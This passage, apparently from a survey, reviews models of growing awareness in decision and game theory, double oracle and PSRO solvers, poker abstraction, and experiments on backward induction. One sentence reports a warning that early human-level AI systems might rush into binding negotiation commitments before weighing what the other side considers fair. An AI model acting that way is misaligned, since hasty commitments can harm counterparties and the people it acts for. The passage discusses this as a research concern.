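Other replies weaken the rule. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) allows a discovery to rule out some old states, so that only the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states stay fixed. If three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a discovery eliminates the third and adds a new one with probability 0.36, the first two end up with 0.4 and 0.24. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) splits the change into an expansion of awareness and an ordinary update on whatever the discovery reveals. Reverse Bayesianism then holds overall only if the update has no effect. *Dynamic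 Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) models people who reason about their own and each other's awareness, and doesn't require the ratios to stay fixed.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that the standard theory needs amending. Many philosophers think it could handle new possibilities only by using "catch-all" propositions such as "something else happens", which they consider defective. De Canson rejects this argument and describes becoming aware as becoming better at telling possibilities apart. A player who had given "some other plan" a probability of 0.2 could then, on thinking of a particular plan, divide that 0.2 between it and the remaining unknown plans, and leave her other probabilities unchanged.

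In a game, an opponent may have caused the discovery deliberately. Someone who mentions a new possibility usually has a reason, so his choice to mention it is evidence about him. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who offers a menu of contracts to an agent with private information. The agent may make her aware of types of agent she hadn't considered. The principal then keeps the old ratios between probabilities only among the types she still can't rule out, so that her new beliefs don't conflict with the agent's incentives.

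### Expecting to discover more

In Karni and Vierø's original model, the player never expects another discovery, however many she has made. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) describes someone who expects more discoveries. At each point, she adds "none of the above" to the consequences she knows. This may stand for one unknown consequence, several or none, and she can't tell unknown consequences apart until she encounters them.

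Planning is difficult for her because every future period may bring no discovery, one discovery or several, and each would change what she can imagine happening later. Vierø keeps the problem manageable by assuming that she lumps the unknown consequences together. The agent also can't know how much she will value things she has yet to discover, so she uses an estimate of her future utility function based on what she knows now. In Vierø's application to investment, the agent chooses her current consumption *c*ₜ to maximise

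*u*(*c*ₜ) + E[β*u*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + β²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …],

where β is a discount factor and the future amounts are her current estimates of what she will consume.

A decision maker in Vierø's model follows her plan as long as she discovers nothing. After a discovery she may abandon it but still consider it the right plan given what she was aware of when she made it. An investor who receives a kind of dividend she had never imagined has to revise her expectations for every later period as well as the current one. Prices in the model therefore fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew.

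The set of actions stays fixed in this model, and only consequences can be new. A could treat an unknown reply by B as an unknown consequence of playing across, but the model doesn't suit a player who expects to find a new move of her own. Vierø notes that nobody had yet dealt with that case within this framework, even for a single discovery.

### Playing again in a larger game

*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* studies players who repeat the same game and discover moves by seeing others use them. In its first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee, who has three ways of doing it. She is aware of only two, and delegating looks better to her whichever of those he chooses. The employee prefers the third, which gives him 10 and her nothing. The existing solution concepts for games with unawareness all predict that she delegates and he picks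 the third option. But this can't be a lasting pattern of behaviour, because once she has seen the third option, she does the job herself the next time.

After a round, the players face the "discovered version" of the game they have just played. The moves and payoffs are the same, but each player's information sets now lie in trees that include whatever she has become aware of. Her information about her opponents' past moves within the game otherwise stays the same. The discovered version depends only on the moves that players made, because they learn nothing from plans that weren't carried out.

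A discovery process is a sequence of such games, together with a rule for how people play each of them. Every discovery process ends in a self-confirming game, in which play reveals nothing new. This is because players never lose awareness, so the process can't return to a game it has left, and a finite tree of moves allows only finitely many versions of the game.

The result holds for any rule of play, even a foolish one. Burkhard Schipper, the model's author, narrows down the outcomes by looking at processes in which players use only rationalisable strategies, the ones that survive the elimination procedure of Heifetz and colleagues. Every player always has at least one such strategy, so such a process exists for every starting game.

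Schipper also proves that some such process leads to a self-confirming game with a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalisable strategies. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's awareness stays constant along the path of play, each player does the best she can given her beliefs, and nothing she sees contradicts them. She may still be wrong about what others would have done at points play never reached.

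### Moves that nobody ever discovers

Players in a self-confirming game can stay unaware of moves forever, and the small example is such a game. If A has overlooked B's down move, she plays down, which ends the game before B gets a turn. She could play B a thousand times, collecting 1 each time, without seeing any evidence that both could do better.

In Schipper's second example, the manager doesn't know about the employee's third option, and the employee doesn't know that she could respond to one of his other options with a move that is best for both of them. He takes the third option because it looks better to him than the one she could respond to. She then discovers his third option, but he never learns about her move because his choice gives her no chance to make it. She would gladly tell him about it, but the rules of the game don't let her.

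If the employee had mistakenly chosen the option he thought was worse in the first round, she would have replied with the good move. He would have discovered it, and both would have had the best outcome from then on. She would have remained unaware of his third option, because he would have had no reason to use it again. How well people play therefore affects which moves they discover, and they can discover less by playing better.

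Players can sometimes reveal a move on purpose. In another of Schipper's examples, two players play a game twice. They want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Player 1 can also opt out for a payoff of 2, but player 2 doesn't know this. Player 1 opts out in the first round, revealing the option to player 2. When player 1 stays in during the second round, player 2 infers that player 1 must be hoping for more than 2 and goes along with player 1's preferred outcome. Player 2 couldn't have inferred this without learning about the option in the first round.

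Players in this model don't look beyond the current game, which removes an important reason to experiment. Suppose a player can end the game and get 4, or continue with a move that he expects to give him 3. Continuing would let the other player use a move that the first player hasn't thought of. Because he expects less from continuing, the first player ends the game every time and never discovers that move. If he suspected that continuing might lead to "something" and valued that above 4, he would try it once and learn what it was. Schipper sketches this extension but leaves a full theory of experimenting to later work.

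The model also assumes that players learn their own payoffs by the end of each game. Schipper mentions X-rays as a possible counterexample, since Röntgen discovered them without immediately realising they could be harmful. He keeps the assumption because without it the game would leave out part of the situation it is meant to describe.

### Discovery by thinking instead of watching

Schipper's players discover only what they observe during play. If they can also make discoveries by thinking, a game may still change even when play reveals nothing new. A could play down, see nothing unusual, and later think of B's down move. For the game to count as self-confirming, every player would also need to have either no reason to search further or no chance of finding anything.

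As long as players never forget a discovery, awareness must still settle eventually, because it can grow only finitely many times. But the same moves can now lead to different next games, since one player in A's position might find the move while another who saw identical play doesn't. If players can forget discoveries, as they can in a machine game where memory lowers their payoff, awareness may never settle, because a player could find a move, forget it and find it again indefinitely.

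Discoveries made by thinking are also private. When the employee uses his third option, he knows the manager has seen it. If she had found it by thinking, he might still believe she was unaware of it, and she might not know what he believed. The next game would have to represent this uncertainty, for example with extra moves by nature.

Repeated play makes thinking more valuable, since a player can use a discovery again. In the earlier example, thinking lowers A's payoff by 0.2 and finds B's down move half the time. If she believes with probability 0.4 that B has overlooked the move, discovering it gains her only 0.2 in a single game. A half chance of that is worth 0.1, so thinking isn't worthwhile. Now suppose they play five times, B's awareness doesn't change, and A remembers what she finds. After the discovery, she plays across once to see how B replies. If he plays down, which has probability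 0.6, she gains 1 in each of the other four games. Otherwise she goes back to playing down. The discovery is then worth 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.6, and a half chance of making it is worth 1.3, so thinking is worthwhile, although a player who considered only the current game would never do it.

### Whether play settles down as well

Schipper shows that the players' view of the game eventually stops changing, but he doesn't model how they learn about each other's behaviour after that. Tada (2023), in *Theoretical Studies in Unawareness and Discovery Process*, notes that Schipper's theorem therefore doesn't establish that play converges to an equilibrium. Tada studies a simpler process for games in which everyone moves at once. Each player plays a best reply to what the others did in the previous round, and adds any unfamiliar moves she saw to her picture of the game.

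Tada proves that this process always leads to games that share a set of strategies known to all players. If players choose from this set, their best replies also lie within it. Economists call such a set "closed under rational behaviour". The result is weaker than convergence to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so players who choose the best reply to their opponent's last move keep switching between heads and tails. The smallest closed set in this game contains every strategy, so the theorem does not rule any out.

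Tada also considers coordination games in which players can copy the moves they discover. In Schipper's model, a player who sees an opponent make an unfamiliar move learns that the opponent can make it, but still can't make it herself. Tada lets her add it to her own moves, and shows that there is an equilibrium from which the players go on to coordinate in the next round.

### Commitments made before a discovery

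Vierø's agent changes her plan whenever a discovery gives her a reason to. This can leave her worse off when others respond to what they expect her to do. *Open minded updatelessness* compares ways of treating an earlier commitment after a discovery.

The paper warns that early AI systems with general, human-level abilities might rush into updateless policies to gain the advantage of committing first, before considering, for example, what the other side in a negotiation might regard as fair.

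The post's main example is a game of chicken, in which each of two drivers can dare or swerve. One driver, a predictor, moves first and perfectly foresees how the other, Alice, will respond to each of his moves. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, he swerves and she gets 0, so she commits to always daring.

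She then sees the predictor dare, which she had not expected, and it occurs to her that he may be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever she does. A closed-minded agent ignores this thought and dares as planned. An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it, and follows the policy that would have been best under that probability.

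| Initial probability of a crazy predictor | Alice's average payoff from always daring | Her payoff from swerving when he dares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 |

She should swerve if the probability that the predictor is crazy, as she judged it before she saw him dare, is above 0.1. If it was 0.05, she keeps her commitment and dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and they will crash. She accepts the crash because if her policy were to swerve here, a normal predictor would have dared too, and she was far more likely to meet a normal one.

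#### Objections to open-minded commitments

An opponent can exploit open-mindedness. If Alice would swerve after thinking of crazy predictors, a normal predictor can dare in order to put the idea in her head. She then gets −1 against him, while a closed-minded Alice would get 0. *Open minded updatelessness* considers a version of open-mindedness that refuses to revise a commitment whenever revising would allow this exploitation. But if half of all predictors are crazy, Alice averages −5 with that version instead of −1. The post shows that no policy can always be both safe from this kind of exploitation and the best one judged from the start, and it favors the exploitable version. That choice is easy to defend for these payoffs, since Alice gives up 1 against a normal predictor to avoid losing 9 more against a crazy one.

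The proposal depends heavily on the revised initial probability but leaves open how to choose it. Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't help Alice, because she originally had only one type of predictor in mind. Giving each type a probability of one half is simple, but the post calls that unrealistic and suggests she might instead consider what kinds of process could have produced her opponent. Two open-minded agents who reason differently about this could make opposite choices in the same position. An opponent who can't tell how Alice sets her probabilities therefore can't be sure how far to rely on her commitment.

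An agent might also want to stop being open-minded. The post gives three possible reasons: revising takes more computation, it may lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't currently endorse, and others may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a stronger commitment. But an agent can't always follow a fixed policy. If a player discovers a rule that forbids the move she committed to, she has to choose another.

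A's case is simpler than Alice's because B doesn't choose his reply by predicting A's policy. If A had decided to play down before discovering B's down move, she would gain nothing by sticking to that decision. When she evaluates her options from the start, taking B's down move into account, across is better if the probability that B has overlooked the move is below one half, and in that case she should switch.

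A player can also try to discover new possibilities by thinking before she commits. Suppose that Alice would certainly think of crazy predictors if she took the time, but that the predictor would use the delay to commit to daring. She would then have to swerve and get −1. If she instead commits at once to always daring, and keeps to it, her average payoff is −10 times the probability that the predictor is crazy. Rushing is therefore better only if that probability is below 0.1, but she can't estimate it without the thinking she would skip by rushing.

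## Solving a game by adding moves as they are found

Some games, such as no-limit poker, are too large for any computer to solve in full. Programmers instead solve a smaller version and enlarge it when they find that something useful is missing. They developed these methods to compute equilibria, not to model awareness, but the methods show how computing can produce strategies that were missing earlier.

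### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that has to reach a goal while an adversary watches for it with hidden sensors. The robot chooses a path and the adversary places the sensors, without either seeing the other's choice. The paper treats this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The number of possible paths is enormous, and there are 4,950 ways to place two sensors in 100 positions.

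It is much easier to find the best path against a known mixture of sensor placements, because this is an ordinary route-finding problem. A procedure that finds a best response is called an oracle, and the double oracle algorithm uses one for each player:

1. Start with a list of one arbitrary strategy for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players can use only the strategies on their lists.
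3. Search the full game for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy.
4. Stop if neither response improves on what the player already gets. Otherwise, add the responses to the lists and return to step 2.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Their lists grow in the same way:

| Round | Strategies on each list | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Payoff from that response |
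|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing better | 0 |

The algorithm always stops in a finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy. When it stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

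In a zero-sum game, the best responses also limit how far the current solution could be from the correct one. Player 1's equilibrium payoff is at most what her best response earns against player 2's current mixture, and at least what her current mixture earns against his best response. In rock-paper-scissors, these limits are 1 and −1 in the first two rounds and both 0 in the third. Because the gap doesn't shrink until the last round, it is a poor measure of how much work is left. But once it closes, the search is certainly complete, whereas a player searching for a move she can't describe can't be sure she has finished.

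### How many strategies the algorithm has to add

The algorithm had to add every strategy in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium uses all three. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the algorithm would never add it. Similarly, the robot never needs to consider a path with a loop in it.

McMahan and colleagues compared the double oracle algorithm with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, applied to the whole problem. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible sensor placements, linear programming took 8,713 seconds, partly because the software was running out of memory. The double oracle algorithm took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. On a smaller map, the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds. They note that their method would be slower than solving the game directly if it had to add every strategy.

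This can happen when the equilibrium uses many strategies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example in which one player chooses a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. With 20 digits, the exact equilibrium requires all of the roughly one million strings, but a good approximation requires far fewer. If both players choose at random from the same 100 strings, the first player wins 99% of the time, and switching to a string outside the list would raise this only to 100%.

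The algorithm can also be slow when the equilibrium is simple. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, each player names a whole number below some limit. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name the highest number allowed. But if the algorithm starts with 0 as each player's only strategy, the best response is 1, then 2, and so on, so it adds every number in turn. If players give their numbers as 20 binary digits, it has to add more than a million strategies, although the game's rules are short.

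Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle methods usually need only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even for very large games. Their worst-case results for game trees depend on the algorithm making the least helpful choice whenever several equilibria or best responses are equally good.

### A version for game trees

The number of complete strategies grows very quickly with the size of a game tree. A player with 20 information sets and two moves at each has more than a million pure strategies. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) adds sequences of a player's own moves instead of complete strategies. With perfect recall, the player in this example has only 41 sequences, one ending in each of her 40 moves and one containing no moves.

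A sequence specifies a player's moves in only part of the tree, so the algorithm gives each player a default move at every information set not yet in the restricted game. The default can be as simple as the first legal move on a list.

A new sequence may also lead to a point where the other player has no moves in the restricted game. The algorithm treats that point as a temporary ending and assigns it the payoff that player would get by following her defaults against a best response. This payoff is never more than she could get by playing well, and Bošanský and colleagues use this property to prove that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium. With one of Halpern and Rêgo's virtual moves, by contrast, the player can only guess the payoffs.

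Bošanský and colleagues compared their algorithm with linear programming on the full game. In one test, an evader tried to cross a border area patrolled by two units. Another used a simplified form of poker.

| | Border game | Simplified poker |
|---|---|---|
| Time with linear programming | 352 seconds | 278 seconds |
| Time with the fastest double oracle version | 21 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Sequences added for player 1 | 193 (13.2%) | 6,572 (1.75%) |
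| Sequences added for player 2 | 692 (0.25%) | 6,599 (1.76%) |

The gain was smaller in poker because the restricted game had to become much larger. Solving the successive restricted games took 109 of the 183 seconds, compared with 2 of the 21 seconds in the border game. On smaller poker games, linear programming was often faster.

The double oracle algorithm also saves memory. A version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks has about a billion points in its game tree. Linear programming ran out of memory on it, but the double oracle algorithm solved it in just under five hours and added less than 1% of each player's sequences. Ordering the moves so that promising ones came first cut the time to about two hours.

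### Learning the best responses

In the largest games, even an exact best response is too hard to find. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use approximate best responses instead. A program typically learns each one by reinforcement learning, playing many times and adjusting its behaviour according to the results. The program also estimates the payoffs in the restricted game from simulated play, as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes. Researchers have used such methods for StarCraft and for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

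The stopping rule is less reliable when a learning program replaces the exact oracle. An exact oracle finds a better strategy whenever one exists, but a learning program may fail to learn it.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well PSRO works also depends on which mixture of known strategies it responds to. Most versions choose this mixture using only the payoffs among those strategies. For any such rule, there are games in which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

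Their own method learns responses to several different mixtures. For each response, it estimates how much a full-game opponent could win against the best mixture of the list with that response included, then adds the response that makes this amount smallest. They tested the method on 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prizes. After 153.6 million steps of simulated play, the amount an opponent could win, which is 0 at an exact equilibrium, was about 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.132 for the best of the other methods.

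These scores are estimates averaged over four runs. The estimate for the new method rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although the true value can't rise when the list of strategies only grows. The estimates must contain errors of roughly that size, but the advantage over standard PSRO is several times larger than those errors. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, standard PSRO did about as well or slightly better.

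Comparing several responses helps only if one of them is a real advance. In the game of naming numbers, the best response to any mixture is at most one higher than the highest number in it, so the new method would still have to climb one number at a time.

Other recent work reduces the computation the procedure needs. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simulating games took most of the running time. Their version avoids the simulations and keeps a limited number of strategies, discarding some as it adds others. Discarding strategies saves resources, but the simple argument that the algorithm must stop because its lists keep growing no longer applies. If a player of rock-paper-scissors could keep only two moves, she could never reach the equilibrium, and a good opponent would win at least one third per game on average.

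Some methods now use a language model to find the best response. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the language model writes the response as a readable program, whereas reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network that is hard to interpret. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the same cycle of solving a game and adding to it to find problem-solving rules, which are written with language models.

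### When an opponent makes a bet the program left out

In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player may bet any legal amount up to all of her remaining chips. The two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs therefore solve a simplified game, called an abstraction, that includes only some of the possible bets. The result is a complete but approximate strategy, known as a blueprint. An opponent can still bet an amount that the abstraction doesn't include.

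The program can respond by treating the bet as one already in its model, which poker researchers call action translation. Suppose the pot contains 100 chips, the model includes bets of 50 and 100, and the opponent bets 74 in the final round. If the program rounds this to 50, it calculates that it would pay 50 chips for a chance to win 150, so calling seems worthwhile with any hand that wins more than 25% of the time. But it would actually pay 74 for a chance to win 174, and needs to win about 30% of the time. With a hand that wins 27% of the time, the program expects to gain 4 chips by calling but loses about 7 on average. An opponent who knows how the program rounds can choose his bets to exploit this.

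The program can also build a new, more detailed tree that starts from the actual bet, and solve it during play. This is hard because the right strategy in one part of a game with hidden information can depend on payoffs in other parts. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin toss that only player 1 sees. She can sell the coin, which gives her 0.50 if it landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. She loses 1 if he guesses correctly and wins 1 if he doesn't.

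Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, which holds player 1 to an average of 0. If the two sale values were swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though nothing about the guessing itself would change.

Now suppose player 2's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise give up, which counts as a wrong guess. Player 1 can earn 0.50 on average against this. Player 2 tries to improve on it by assuming that player 1 follows her own blueprint, in which she lets him guess three quarters of the time after heads and half the time after tails. Heads is then 60% likely whenever he has to guess, so he decides always to guess heads. This extra thinking makes him easier to exploit, because player 1 can now earn 0.75 by selling after heads and letting him guess only after tails.

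Safe methods prevent this by adding an option to the tree that the program solves. Player 1 can leave the subgame and take what she could have earned against the blueprint. Player 2 can always hold her to that amount by following the blueprint, so an optimal solution never makes him more exploitable.

Brown and Sandholm adapted such methods to bets outside the program's tree. They found that solving a new subgame performed significantly better than action translation, the best method until then. Repeating the process as the hand continued made the program much harder to exploit. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

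Programs have continued to leave out moves. Pluribus later played no-limit hold'em at a superhuman level against several opponents. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) reports that Pluribus also relied on abstraction, in its case to group similar cards and situations. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) describes leaving out actions as widely used, citing a system from 2024. It also notes that grouping situations in more detail usually, but not always, produces stronger play.

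### What the programmer supplies

An unexpected bet resembles a discovery in a game with awareness, because the opponent makes a move missing from the program's tree and the program responds by solving a larger tree. But the programmer knew about such bets and left them out to save computation. The program also has the full rules of poker, so it can check that the bet is legal and work out what might follow.

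Double oracle methods also depend on knowing the full game. The oracle searches that game, so every strategy it finds was already possible under the rules the programmer gave it. The program lacks strategies it hasn't yet computed, whereas a person may lack the concept needed to describe a move.

Some recent systems specify less of the game in advance. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the policies and the environments those policies have to work in. The possibilities are still limited to what the models can produce and the system can test.

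In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass compare their model with the use of abstraction in poker. Both involve limited computation, and both can produce players who forget, because an abstraction often merges situations that a player with perfect recall could tell apart. In poker research, the analyst specifies the information sets of the smaller game, whereas in Halpern and Pass's model the information sets depend on the machine the player chooses.

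Poker researchers also usually look for a Nash equilibrium, while Halpern and Pass want each player's strategy to remain a best response after an unexpected move. This difference matters in the small example with A and B. If the double oracle algorithm starts from the equilibrium in which A plays down and B plans to play across, it stops at once and never adds B's down move, although both players would do better if A played across and B played down.

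This problem is less serious in two-player poker, which is zero-sum. As Bošanský and colleagues point out, an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a player at least the game's value even if the opponent does something unexpected, though it may not take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. According to Halpern and Pass, taking full advantage of them requires a model of how weaker players make decisions, and most poker research hasn't focused on this.

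## Testing the models on how people find strategies

Taking advantage of a weaker player's mistakes requires knowing how people look for a strategy. Many experiments on this use games with very short rules, so participants can name every legal move from the start and only have to discover a plan. Their awareness, in Halpern and Rêgo's sense, never grows. Experimenters can use these games to learn how far ahead people look and how much effort it takes them. To study unawareness, an experimenter has to present people with a possibility they did not have in mind.

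### Learning to reason backwards

In the game of 21, two players start from 0 and take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total. Whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 18 is sure to win, because her opponent can only make it 19 or 20, and she can reach 21 from either. The same reasoning applies to 15, 12 and so on down to 0, so a player wins by always leaving her opponent a multiple of 3. The total starts at 0, so the second player can always do this by adding 2 when the first player adds 1, and 1 when the first player adds 2.

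The game can go 17,711 different ways, but the backward argument takes only seven steps. Even so, Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler (2010), in *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, found that most participants played badly at first. They distinguish two insights: realising that there may be a way to play that always wins, and working out what it is. Participants played both the game of 21 and a shorter version that ends at 6, and those who began with the shorter game did better in the longer one.

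The short game may have helped by showing players that a solution exists. It is also identical to the end of the game of 21, from a total of 15 onwards, so players who had learned to leave their opponent 3 short of the target already knew part of the longer solution and could use it without any general insight.

Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, tracked players' learning move by move. In the game, a marker starts on square 1 and two players take turns moving it forward by one, two or three squares. Whoever reaches square 15 wins. A player who has to move from square 11, 7 or 3 loses if the opponent plays well, so the first player should open by moving to 3.

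Seventy-two people played 20 rounds, each against a fixed partner. The player who won more rounds received $20 and the other received nothing. If they tied, each received $4. From every square except the losing ones, exactly one move keeps the win, and Gneezy and colleagues counted any other move as an error. Someone moving at random would err about two thirds of the time.

| Squares the player moves from | Error rate, first ten rounds | Error rate, last ten rounds | Average round of the last error |
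|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 52% | 12% | 8.1 |
| 4–6 | 34% | 4% | 4.7 |
| 8–10 | 9% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 12–14 | 0% | 0% | none |

Players learned the end of the game first and the opening last. In the final round they made one error in 145 moves from winning squares, and afterwards all of them described the winning strategy in writing. The written answers are stronger evidence than the moves, because nearly all of those moves came from half of the participants. If the player who starts makes no mistakes, her partner never gets to move from a winning square.

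The error rates fall gradually, but they would do so even if each player understood the whole game all at once, provided that different players did so in different rounds. Gneezy and colleagues also asked another 16 people to think aloud during ten rounds, which gives evidence of how individuals learned. One of them worked out the full solution before making a move. The other 15 discovered the losing squares in stages, and nobody recognised 7 before 11 or 3 before 7. Four had still not recognised 3 when the session ended.

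At first, many of the 16 players reasoned forwards. The game tree was too large to keep in mind, so they ignored parts of it, often by assuming that the opponent would make a move that let them win. They changed their approach because they reached square 11 and saw that every move from there loses. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that players don't need a separate easy game to learn from, because each round of a hard game ends with an easy one.

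Fifty-two of the original players went on to a game with 17 squares and steps of up to four, in which the losing squares are 2, 7 and 12. Someone who had only memorised 3, 7 and 11 would open with 3, which lets the opponent win. In the first five rounds the error rate on the opening squares was 33%, although random moves would now be wrong 75% of the time. This suggests that players had learned a method as well as a list of squares. But everyone who played the second game had already played the first, so it isn't clear how well beginners would have done.

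#### Checking the same conclusion again

Response times are some evidence of how much effort each step takes. Players thought for 9.2 seconds on losing squares and 6.7 seconds on winning ones, even though no move from a losing square helps against good play. They may have been looking for a way to avoid losing, and they also learned the most from losing squares.

Even after their last mistake, players took longer on squares further from the end. They needed 4.0 seconds on squares 12 to 14, 6.6 seconds on squares 8 to 10 and 8.2 seconds on square 7. Backward induction doesn't predict this, because a player who has established that square 11 is lost can treat it as the end of the game and stop there. Players who thought aloud kept repeating the whole line of play up to square 15.

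A machine game could explain the repetition if storing a result reduced a player's utility more than working it out again. Gneezy and colleagues explain it more simply, as players checking earlier conclusions they weren't sure of. Halpern and Pass's players know exactly what each program does, so they never have this reason to repeat a calculation.

### What people look at when they bargain

People can also depart from backward induction on purpose. Someone who offers a generous share in a negotiation may have failed to think ahead, or may think a generous share is fair. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) separated these explanations with a bargaining game of up to three rounds, in which two players divide a different amount of money each round.

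Suppose two players take turns offering to split an amount that is $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. Whoever makes the last offer can keep nearly all of the $1.25, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. The player who would make the last offer will therefore accept $1.25 in the second round. This leaves $1.25 for the other player, who will therefore accept $1.25 in the first round. This was also the equilibrium offer in the experiment, where an equal split would have been $2.50.

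| Opponent | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| Another participant | $2.11 |
| A program known to play optimally | $1.84 |
| The same kind of program, after teaching in backward induction | $1.22 |

Even people who care about fairness have little reason to be generous to a program. Replacing the human opponent with a program lowered the average offer by 27 cents, and teaching lowered it by another 62. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness some of it.

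The experimenters also recorded which amounts participants looked at on a computer display. Without teaching, participants didn't look at the amounts in the order backward induction requires, or for long enough. This rules out the idea that they had done the full calculation and then decided to be kind, but it doesn't show why they didn't complete it. A participant who expects an agreement in the first round may see no point in studying the third. Participants who were taught may also have learned what the experimenters wanted, as well as how to calculate.

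People learned quickly, which suggests that the calculation was not beyond them. They seem to have lacked the procedure, or not to have thought of using it. A fixed limit on steps fits this result less well than Halpern and Pass's sketch of a player who starts with a few programs and acquires more. A penalty for each step could also explain the result, but only if teaching made the calculation much easier.

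When trained participants bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. A person who makes a high offer may therefore still be able to think ahead. She may expect an untrained opponent to refuse a low one, much as A plays down when she doubts that B has noticed his best move.

Participants might also think harder if more money were at stake. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants play a game that backward induction can solve. As its title indicates, failures also occur when the prizes are large. If computation takes effort, either it takes these contestants a lot of effort or they don't know which computation to do.

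### Planning depth and practice

*Short Sight in Extensive Games* includes how far a player can see in the description of the game. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied whether this distance changes with experience. Chess is too complex to estimate precisely how deeply people plan, while many laboratory tasks are so simple that even a beginner can plan as deeply as the task allows.

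They compromised on a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, each trying to get four in a row. Players can see every legal move, since they can place a piece on any empty square, but there are 42,840 possible sequences for the first three moves alone.

The researchers can't observe planning depth, so they estimate it by fitting a model to people's moves. The model is based on best-first search, which repeatedly extends the line of play that looks most promising. According to a talk summary, *Human planning in large state spaces*, the model also predicts eye movements, response times and moves in positions it wasn't fitted to. The main finding is that players search more deeply as they become more skilled.

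An expert could also choose better moves by recognising good positions at a glance, without looking further ahead. *Searching for answers* (2023), a short commentary on the study, explains that psychologists have long disagreed about whether recognition or looking ahead matters more. Eye movements and response times help to distinguish the two because they reflect how a player reached a move as well as which move the player chose. Still, depth is defined within one model, and another model might attribute more of experts' skill to recognition.

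The finding means that an analyst whose theory says computation takes effort shouldn't assume that beginners and experts search to the same depth. It doesn't show what practice changes. Each step may take less effort, or players may waste fewer steps on bad lines and so search deeper with the same effort. Measuring depth alone can't distinguish these explanations, but counting the positions a player examines in a fixed time might.

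### Adding an unexpected prize

The experiments described so far leave participants' awareness unchanged. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tried to change it in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2021). They tested whether people then keep the ratios between their old probabilities, as Karni and Vierø proposed.

In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn. It contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, but participants didn't know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then produced a hidden second urn, revealed a new prize worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied the second urn's 15 balls into the first. Participants estimated the probabilities again.

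The experimenters could not completely surprise participants without deceiving them, because they would have had to rule out a change and then pay people according to it. They therefore told some participants that the urn contained exactly two prizes and gave them no warning of new balls, but did not let the new balls affect their first payment. Other participants knew that new balls might arrive at any time, and for them the new balls counted toward payment.

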